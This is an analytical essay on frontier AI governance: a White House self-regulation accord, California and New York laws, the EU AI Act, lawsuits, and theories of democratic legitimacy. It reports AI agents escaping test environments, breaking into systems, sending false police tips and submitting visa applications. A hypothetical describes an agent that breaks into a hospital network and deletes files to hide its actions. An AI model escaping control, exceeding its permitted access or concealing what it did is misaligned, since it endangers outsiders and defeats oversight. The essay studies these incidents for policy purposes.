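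A broken promise can sometimes have legal consequences anyway. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, for example by advertising outside audits that never took place. But Duball notes that Trump left the FTC off a list of agencies that could deal with bad actors, and the accord's wording is so general that a company could usually argue it had complied.

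In Bovens's terms, the accord creates a forum inside each company, where staff and a hired auditor report to the company's own directors. No regulator receives their reports, the company does not have to publish them, and the accord sets no penalty for leaving a problem unfixed. It also gives nobody new authority to stop a model. A board could already delay a release, and the accord does not say when it should.

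The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). They also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and it could become a start toward binding law, because a legislature can more easily require audits once several companies have shown how to carry them out.

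Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was unwise to put "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Both points are reasonable. Companies need freedom to try new safety methods, but the law could still require them to tell a regulator when those methods fail.

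### What has happened since the accord

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

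On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). A working group will deal with the accord itself. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

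The companies' own progress is harder to judge. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the six companies were still working on different versions of self-regulation in late October. Anthropic has given METR access, but Amodei had committed the company to that separately. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. A company can therefore cite an existing committee or evaluator as proof that it is honouring the accord, when it may have changed nothing.

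The White House soon wanted more than the accord gave it. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force responded by telling AI companies to report such incidents and repair any harm. It warned that this process was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification."

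This fills one of the accord's gaps, since the government would at least hear about accidents. But Congress has passed no law requiring AI developers to report them, and a task force can't create a legal duty on its own. Companies have reason to heed the warning mainly because the government can hurt them in other ways, such as through export controls and supply-chain designations. A company could reasonably decide to report every incident to avoid such treatment, but it still wouldn't know what counts as an incident, how quickly it must report one, or what would happen if it reported late.

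The choice of official is also awkward. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, will build the reporting system. Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic while negotiating with the company over its contract. A reporting system depends on candour, and Anthropic might hesitate to tell him everything about an embarrassing accident.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year before the accord, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, a threshold meant to capture only the largest developers. Most of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year, counting their affiliates.

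These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

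SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't set a level of safety its models must meet. If Google wrote the accord's outside audit into its framework, the audit would become a binding duty, and California's attorney general could sue if Google skipped it. Google could later remove the promise by publishing a revised framework with its reasons for the change.

The largest penalty is $1 million per violation. In 2026 Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 12 minutes. The company would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit than about the fine.

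New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds for computing and revenue. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, requires faster incident reports than California does, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given courts a reason to stop a release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, leaving New York with a reporting law like California's.

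Companies complain that it is confusing to have different AI laws in different states, and Trump has tried to get rid of the state laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. But a president can't cancel a state's law by executive order. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. By the time of the accord, Congress had tried and failed to pre-empt the state laws, which would have meant replacing them with a federal law or with none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such measure from a budget bill. The companies' complaint is weaker now that New York has copied so much of California's law.

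### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to make models released before then comply. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

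The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, the maximum would be over $1 billion.

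These powers give the Commission real stop authority, but it has barely had time to use them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, following the two companies' disclosures about their escaped agents.

The investigations may depend on an exemption. The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts the companies' tests. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company's computers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose to collect data, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well. The Commission may have a better case if models already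 on sale in Europe have the same weaknesses.

### One accident under five sets of rules

Suppose a San Francisco company with $10 billion in annual revenue is testing an unreleased AI agent that exceeds all the computing thresholds. On Monday 1 March 2027 the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital group that operates in New York and Brussels. It deletes files to hide what it has done. Doctors lose access to patients' records, and a patient in each city dies after receiving the wrong drug. The company's engineers discover all this on Wednesday 3 March.

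| Rules | Who must hear about it | How soon | What the authority can do | Can it halt anything? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The company's own board committee | No deadline | No public authority has a role | No, though the directors could |
| White House demand of October 2026 | The federal government | Promptly, with no stated deadline | Insist on repairs, with no stated penalty | Not under the demand itself |
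| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Receive the report, and sue for up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Receive the report, and sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act, if it covers the test | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, or ten days for a death under a voluntary code | Demand documents, test the model, and fine the company | Yes, sales in the EU |

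The company would have to report to New York by Saturday 6 March and to California by 18 March. If the agent were still in the hospitals' systems and lives were at imminent risk, SB 53 would also require the company to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU's ten-day limit comes from a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

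All these deadlines depend on the company understanding what has happened. A 15-day limit does little good if it starts only after a misunderstanding like OpenAI's, which lasted two months.

The deaths in this example also matter because, under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only in some circumstances and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent had copied a million patient records and hurt nobody, the company might not have had to tell California. The same could be true of the actual break-in at Hugging Face. The nuclear industry learned from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse that near misses matter, and a law meant to give early warning of disasters should cover them.

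Nobody listed in the table can order the company to stop testing the agent. The Commission could keep a finished model out of Europe, but the company could continue testing it in San Francisco, where the danger arose. An American court might order a halt if someone brought a case, but that would take time, and the court would have to accept the legal theory behind it.

### Proposals in Congress and Amodei's plan

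When the companies signed the accord, talks between Republican and Democratic senators had stalled, and it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined the executives at the White House, pledged "steady hands" but no legislation. Duball adds that Johnson thought technological change had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. Such change is a good reason to keep technical details out of a law, but a rule that companies must report accidents would not go out of date so quickly.

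*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, who promised to keep pushing it. One senator can block a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, so the objection doesn't show that most senators opposed it. There had been some agreement between the parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that two weeks before the accord, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Bills that haven't passed will expire in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Democrats could then pass a bill more easily, but Trump could veto it.

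Amodei set out a more ambitious plan in November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block a training run that was too risky. A developer that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

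In the hospital accident, this plan would mean that embedded evaluators might notice the agent's escape before the company understood it, and that the government could refuse to let the company train a successor until it had fixed the problem. Neither state law nor EU law gives a regulator this power to stop development itself. It is closer to the FDA's power to block a human trial than to its power to keep a finished drug off the market.

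The waiting period addresses a different danger: if a model can do much of the work of designing its successor, a hidden flaw could pass from one model to the next faster than people can check. A delay gives evaluators time to look for these flaws. But someone has to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model, and a developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to describe one large advance as two small ones. The government would also need to know how companies use their unreleased models. Evaluators with good internal access could help, provided they could report their findings to the government without the company's permission.

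### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that a large company asks for expensive rules because it can afford them and its smaller competitors can't. Ogus makes a similar point about licences. A $20 million audit is a minor expense for Anthropic, but it could consume most of a start-up's funding. Anthropic's staff also know many of the likely evaluators, so the company could gain a good deal of influence over the standards.

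One reply is that a law can exempt small companies, as SB 53 already does with its revenue threshold, and Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier labs. The waiting period would also hurt the leader most, because only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait, and its competitors could use those months to catch up. If Anthropic expects to stay ahead, it is proposing a rule that would often hold it back.

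The charge also uses "capture" more broadly than Carpenter and Moss define it. A company that lobbies for a law may be trying to turn regulation to its own advantage, but lobbying alone doesn't prove it, and companies have sometimes supported rules that also helped the public. Sacks could just as easily make the same criticism of the accord that Trump signed, under which the companies choose their own auditors and report to their own boards.

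The charge is still a good reason to read any bill carefully. Congress could ask who writes the tests, whether the evaluators depend on the largest developers for money, and whether a new company could afford to comply. If an agency with its own experts and budget made those decisions, Anthropic's support for the law would matter much less.

Another objection is that a 90-day wait would help foreign competitors, because it would apply only to American developers unless China agreed to something similar. On the day of the accord, Trump described AI as a race with China in which there was no "second place". The disadvantage to American developers depends on how far ahead they are and how often they would have to wait, so Congress could reduce it by choosing a shorter wait or a higher threshold.

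### Asking a court to stop the companies

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have asked the courts to act instead. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

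California's Unfair Competition Law is unusually broad. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a judge can order a company to stop them. Courts sometimes decide whether a practice is unfair to consumers by weighing its harm against its benefits. The executives' warnings help the plaintiffs because they suggest that the companies knew how serious the danger was. A company would have little credibility if it told the court that the risk was imaginary after its chief executive had told the public to take it seriously.

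The suit has several weak points. Private plaintiffs who use this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, and most people can't show such a loss from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it spends its own resources responding to a practice that threatens its mission. The spending must respond to the practice the organisation is suing over, and the cost of the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

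The plaintiffs would then need to show that developing the next model is unfair, which is harder than showing that it is risky. Amodei's warnings don't prove that a particular training run at Anthropic will hurt anyone. The judge would have to weigh a small and disputed chance of an enormous disaster against new medicines, useful software and many thousands of jobs. The companies could argue that this decision belongs to the legislature, which made it by passing SB 53, a law that requires transparency and doesn't forbid development. California courts sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated questions of economic policy.

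The order would also be difficult to write. A judge would have to define "most advanced", decide whether small improvements to existing models could continue, and find someone to check that five companies were complying. The order would not bind developers in China, or even American developers that the nonprofits had not sued.

A class action over the Hugging Face break-in is more conventional and more likely to succeed. It accuses OpenAI of violating California's law against unauthorised access to computers. Duball, relaying Wired, reports that the plaintiffs reject the idea that OpenAI can escape responsibility because the agents acted autonomously. The case concerns a past event, and the court could award money without deciding the future of the industry, though that would do less to protect people from the next model.

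Even a lawsuit that fails could reveal useful information, as Musk's did when Kolter had to testify about OpenAI's safety committee. If the Public Citizen case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the nonprofits could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. The public might then learn what those executives knew about the dangers when they approved their latest models.

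## Whether private control needs public authorisation

The lawsuits and bills against AI developers mostly concern the harm their models might do. Even if every model turned out to be safe, people could still object that nobody gave a few companies the right to make decisions about these models for everyone else. The philosopher Seth Lazar has developed this objection carefully. He makes a strong case that companies owe outsiders an explanation of what they do, and a good case that some of their decisions need democratic authorisation, though fewer than one might expect.

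### Lazar's argument

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as one-way control. A company has power over you if it can shape your prospects, options or beliefs and you can't do the same to it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Power over other people needs justification. It exposes them to a risk of wrongful interference, makes them less than equal to whoever holds it, and takes decisions about their shared life out of their hands.
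2. Using the power for good ends is not enough to justify it.
3. Whoever holds the power must also use it by proper procedures and have the authority to use it. If they use it to govern, that authority has to come from the people they govern, through democratic procedures.
4. The people they govern must be able to tell whether they meet these standards.

Proper procedures are roughly those of a decent legal system. The rules are public and limited in scope, officials apply them consistently, and people can see the evidence against them and answer it. There is also some way to challenge or replace whoever is in charge. Lazar calls this "procedural legitimacy" and distinguishes it from authority, the right to exercise the power at all. Buchanan and Keohane use "legitimacy" to cover both.

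Lazar accepts that a grave emergency can excuse unaccountable power, but only when nothing less objectionable would work. Anthropic and OpenAI could reasonably claim this excuse for keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret for a few weeks. It would be harder to claim for several years of secrecy, because that is long enough to set up an independent panel.

Lazar argues that having authority depends partly on other people being able to recognise it. In Lazar's example, a town appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger truthfully claims to be a constable and orders you to pick up somebody else's rubbish, but can't prove the claim. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. The authority of OpenAI's safety committee is somewhat easier to recognise, because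 California's attorney general has seen the contract behind some of its powers, but the public has not.

### When building becomes governing

The demand for democratic authority applies to power that someone uses to govern. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms of an institution or community. On this definition, a developer doesn't govern anyone by training a model in a data centre, but does govern the model's users by releasing it with rules about what it will refuse to do. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) gives the example of an image generator that won't draw a celebrity's face. The developer would call this safety, and Lazar agrees that it partly is, but the developer has also decided what its users may do.

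Authority matters more for rules in software than for laws, because software can enforce a rule without publishing it or leaving anyone a way to disobey it. After the cryptography announcement in December, AI models stopped helping some academics with ordinary research. If Congress had banned that research, it would have had to publish the ban, and a cryptographer could have broken it openly and challenged it in court. When a model refuses to help, the cryptographer has no rule to disobey. Lazar calls publicity and the chance to resist "accidental virtues" of law. Laws have them without any special effort by legislators, because a law can't guide people who have never heard of it, but a company that puts its rules into software has to add both deliberately.

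The amount of power matters too. Lazar measures it by how strongly it affects each person, how much of their life it covers, and how many people the same holder has power over. A small firm's recipe chatbot can refuse to discuss veal without raising any deep question about authority, but such questions do arise when hundreds of millions of people use a model for work, news and medical advice.

Danger to outsiders is the hardest case for the definition. A developer that tests an agent carelessly may put hospital patients at risk, but it isn't setting rules for the hospital. It has power over the patients without governing them, so the demand for democratic authority doesn't clearly apply. One reply is that choosing how much danger is acceptable sets a norm for everyone exposed to it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn’t in the Room* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as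 saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them. If OpenAI sets its safety policy on that basis, it is also deciding how much danger is acceptable for people who have never used ChatGPT.

That reply seems right about a deliberate policy for the whole public, but applying it to every factory with a dangerous boiler would make the word "govern" too broad. Lazar's argument is therefore strongest for the rules built into widely used models, and weaker for tests that go wrong or models that thieves might steal, although these could do far more damage.

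### Consent, exit and property

Lazar argues that people's consent to being governed by a company counts only if they have a reasonable alternative, and that giving up digital services altogether is too burdensome to be one. This argument is more convincing about digital life as a whole than about a single chatbot. Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms, and most people could still give up the chatbot without much trouble.

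Lazar's other answer, that consent binds only the person who gives it, is better. A user who shares data may let a company draw conclusions about relatives who shared nothing, and a hospital can agree to a developer's terms without its patients agreeing to anything. Consent carries more weight when the customer is the Pentagon, which has lawyers, negotiates its own terms and can test a model before installing it.

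Dissatisfied customers can also switch to another company's model in an afternoon, without first persuading a majority of voters. Where switching is this easy, the company has less power over its customers and needs less justification for the power it has. But competition protects people only from things that customers notice and mind. Many customers would be happy with a developer that skipped a month of safety tests to release its model early, because most of the danger would fall on other people. Switching is also useless if every supplier has the same rule, such as one that stops all the leading models from helping a cryptographer.

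Owners can also defend their control by saying that the model belongs to them. Lazar concedes that if your power over someone comes from acting within a domain that is properly yours, you may use it however you like. For example, a person who doesn't return someone's love has power over them, but needn't justify the rejection. An AI developer could argue that its models are likewise its own business.

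It is hard to say how far an owner's rights extend. If you own a field, you can decide who may picnic in it, but you can't burn tyres there when the wind is blowing towards a school. Legislatures and courts set these limits, so an owner who appeals to property rights is already relying on public authority. Property rights are a fairly good defence for refusing to sell, since Anthropic didn't owe Mythos Preview to any particular company, though the law has long required innkeepers and railways to serve all comers. They are a poor defence for releasing or testing a product that can hurt people who never bought it.

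### Experts and the state

Voters know little about how to test a language model, and a mistake could be catastrophic, so there seems to be good reason to leave the decision to people who understand the technology. Lazar considers a medical version of this objection, in which most patients would choose a treatment that works better for reasons nobody understands over one that doctors can fully explain.

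Lazar replies that patients have special reasons for trust. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, and doctors usually want what their patients want. AI developers can't run a comparable trial to find out whether a model would deceive them in a situation they haven't thought of, and they make money from releasing the model.

Public authorisation can leave technical work to experts. Congress decided that new drugs need approval and left the decisions to scientists at the FDA, and it can change the rules if it dislikes the results. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

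Lazar wants companies to give explanations that a reasonably competent citizen could use to judge how they make decisions. Companies would not have to publish everything or give a technical account of every output. When publication would be dangerous, a company could explain itself to elected representatives in a secure setting, as the military should when it uses AI against an enemy.

The strongest objection is that power may be more dangerous in the state's hands than in any company's. Austin reports that President Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The Federal Trade Commission had also quietly opened an investigation of the industry. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the White House accord and revealed the investigation the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed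 him to the task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies. Lechterman adds that AI helps states watch their citizens and suppress dissent, which helps officials escape accountability.

Lazar's standards apply to governments too. A president who makes threats on social media follows no better procedure than a chief executive acting on a whim, and winning an election doesn't authorise a president to ignore the law. A statute with clear limits and appeals to a court would be much safer in principle, but it depends on the government obeying its own courts. People who doubt that their government does so are right to want some power to stay in private hands, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows. Their doubt is a reason to divide power over AI between companies and public bodies, but it doesn't give the companies authority over anyone.

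According to Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own alternative, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Unlike FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, the new body has no federal agency overseeing it.

### A wholly benevolent owner

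Suppose one woman owns the most capable AI in the world. She is kind, perfectly informed and impossible to bribe, and she will never die or change her mind. If everyone lives better under her decisions than they would under any government's, it isn't obvious that anyone has a legitimate complaint about her control.

If only results matter, nobody has grounds to object to a private owner who rules well. Republicans, meaning people who value non-domination, would say that everyone is still unfree because only her own goodwill restrains her. Lazar also objects to her rule but doesn't rely on non-domination, because removing every possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable. Lazar takes liberty to mean protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, and this owner creates almost no such risk.

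The remaining objections are that the ruler and her subjects are not equals, and that her subjects don't shape the terms of their own lives. Lazar compares such a community to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. Someone who made the same choices and understood the reasons for them would be more self-determining.

These complaints are real, but they seem unlikely to outweigh very large benefits. If the owner's AI cures a man's daughter of leukaemia, he may not care much that he had no vote. The complaints matter more in practice because actual owners, unlike this one, make mistakes, face competitors and eventually hand over to someone else, so the risk of wrongful interference returns.

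The thought experiment also helps show which complaints the case against democratising AI answers. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wide participation would duplicate existing institutions and use up a lot of resources, which would create injustices of its own. He also argues that it would produce moral oversights and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. These are good reasons to doubt that participation would improve results, but they don't answer the complaints that would remain under the benevolent owner, since people could want a say even if it made the results slightly worse.

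Himmelreich's other objection does apply to those complaints. He denies that AI creates a need for the kind of legitimacy that wide participation is supposed to provide. His view is plausible for software that predicts when a pump needs oil, but much less so for a model that determines what millions of people can ask or make. Himmelreich and Lazar also disagree less than it seems, since Himmelreich wants the public bodies that carry out collective decisions to become more democratic, and Lazar doesn't ask for a vote on every model.

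### Consulting the public on a model's rules

In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution" for Claude, the list of principles Anthropic uses to train it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, treat this as one of the more ambitious experiments of its kind. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes online on short statements about how an AI should behave, and added 1,127 statements of their own. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half the ideas in the public's version matched Anthropic's own. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

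In 2022, Meta held online discussions of bullying in virtual reality with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. OpenAI paid for research on democratic ways to set rules for AI.

Exercises like these can show a company what it has overlooked, but they are poor evidence of authorisation. Anthropic chose the question, the participants and the method of combining their votes, and then decided how much of the result to use. It did not ask the 1,000 Americans whether it should develop a more powerful Claude, and it did not include people outside the United States, who also use Claude. Cohen and Suzor note that companies tend to consult the public quickly and on narrow questions, instead of involving it early, when they are choosing what to build.

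In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes that the public use hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations to draft a constitution that every frontier model in a country must follow. In Abiri's later article, the institution that adopts the rules must respond to the public's proposals and give reasons for any departure from them. A constitution made this way would carry much more authority than a survey whose results a company can ignore. It would also give the state considerable influence over what AI models may say, so courts would need to protect unpopular uses from the majority.

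Opinion polls can't provide authorisation either. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These results suggest that many people don't accept the current arrangement, but none of the questions, as Austin reports them, was about who should decide. A person could want independent standards and still be unsure whether Congress, a new agency or a panel of scientists should write them.

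### Courts inside companies

Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to due process, since it hears appeals and publishes reasons. Lazar finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but says it lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. Abiri makes much the same criticism.

Abiri also cites evidence that such procedures can make people accept power for the wrong reasons. Fu, Xu and Zhang found in 2021 that people in China viewed government policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect than legal form. If legal forms can make censorship seem more legitimate, then users' trust in a company's appeals process is weak evidence that the company ought to be making the rules.

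An internal court is still worth having, because a user who wins an appeal gets an account back and a company that must give reasons may make fewer arbitrary decisions. But the court becomes harmful if legislators treat it as a substitute for a law.

### Letting affected people challenge decisions

Cohen and Suzor doubt that any consultation can settle what the public interest requires, because people disagree about it and new uses of AI keep raising questions. They want people affected by a company's decisions to be able to contest them. This requires that groups can organise, that power is divided among people who can check one another, and that challengers have information from sources besides the company.

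They point to the defeat of Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It sent thousands of notices based on unlawful income averaging. Recipients complained to the department and campaigned on social media, a whistleblower spoke to the press, and lawyers brought a class action. An ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and eventually a Royal Commission investigated, so people whom one body had ignored could try another.

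Few such routes exist inside technology companies, and managers can close the ones that do. Google dissolved an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Much of the ethics board at Axon, the Taser maker, resigned because the company had not consulted it about a plan for armed drones in schools. Reddit removed volunteer moderators who had shut down their forums in protest. According to research that Cohen and Suzor cite, companies also listen more to groups that bring in a lot of revenue.

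Cohen and Suzor therefore suggest protecting a company's internal safety staff from arbitrary dismissal and letting public interest groups enforce the terms of government AI contracts. These measures would provide much of what Lazar means by proper procedures. They would not justify letting the company decide first, but if challengers could force it to reconsider, the decision would no longer be the company's alone. That makes contestability more promising than consultation or an internal court, provided the law guarantees it.

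### Sharing the profits

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund that would hold part of the company for the public's benefit. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

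VandeHei and Allen calculate that if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. Including earlier pledges by founders and employees, about 20% of the company's shares would go to the public good.

Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give shares directly to the public. He then promised every American child one share of SpaceX in 2027, at a cost of about $10.5 billion, or a little under $150 per child. He hasn't explained how he would distribute the shares. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a national investment fund that could pay returns to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money. Altman's plan would probably need approval from Congress.

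All three offers could do a lot of good. They also answer the fair complaint that the public bears much of the risk of AI while investors take most of the profit. But sharing the profits doesn't give people a real say in the decisions. Anthropic wholly owns its fund, so beneficiaries would depend on the company's choices about whom to help. A child with one SpaceX share would have too few votes to overrule Musk. Accepting a payment, even a generous one, also doesn't show that someone has agreed to the risk.

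Altman's proposal at least involves an elected government, but a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed one of the company's models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest before Congress broke it up.

### Putting citizens in charge of companies

In *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas argue that AI companies should answer to citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate. They wrote soon after OpenAI's board fired Altman and had to take him back. They argue that the board gave way so easily because it lacked legitimacy, as four people had made a decision that affected everyone and barely explained it. They propose assemblies because they think governments are too slow to do better.

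An assembly would have had a stronger claim to speak for humanity than four directors who answered to nobody. It might also have insisted on publishing its reasons, which the board badly needed to do. But greater legitimacy would not have stopped OpenAI's employees from threatening to move to Microsoft, and that threat defeated the board.

It is also unclear whom the assembly should represent. OpenAI's users live all over the world, as do the people its models could harm, and no government could organise a fair lottery among them. A national assembly would be easier to set up and could advise a body with recognised authority. In Ireland, for example, an assembly of 99 citizens studied abortion and made recommendations before the 2018 referendum, but parliament and the voters made the decision.

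Lechterman's warning that accountability can serve bad ends applies to all these reforms. An official who faithfully carries out a genocidal regime's orders is fully accountable to it, and engineers can be just as accountable to a boss who cares only about profit. On more demanding views of democracy, people must also have an equal chance to shape the rules. A company that wrote its rules alone would not meet this standard, even if it published them, answered every question and accepted a fine for every breach. Lechterman still thinks records, explanations and penalties are worth having while people disagree about the rules, because these measures can expose wrongs that nearly everyone recognises.

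### If only some of the premises hold

Someone might think that good results are enough to justify power over others. They would not object in principle to a private company controlling a dangerous technology, provided it did so well. But they would need to know whether it did, and the company is a poor source because it profits from a favourable answer. Even this view therefore supports giving outsiders access to test results and accident records.

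A second person might agree with Lazar that procedures matter too but see no need for democratic authority. They could ask a company to publish its rules, apply them consistently and allow independent appeals. The company could do all this voluntarily, but only a law could stop it from abandoning these practices later.

The argument applies to fewer decisions if a company can build and test dangerous models without governing anyone. Ordinary safety law would then have to protect people from escaped agents and stolen models, as it protects them from unsafe factories. That law doesn't depend on a theory of democracy, since people have a right not to be injured whether or not anyone governs them.

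If all the premises hold, a company whose models set rules for much of public life needs permission from a public body that citizens can influence and, if necessary, replace. The company could stay privately owned, as drug companies are. A defender of the AI developers could fairly say that California has already given permission on behalf of Californians, because its legislature considered frontier AI and chose to require reports instead of licences. But that legislature can't give permission for everyone else affected by the same models, and Congress hasn't given it by failing to agree on a bill.
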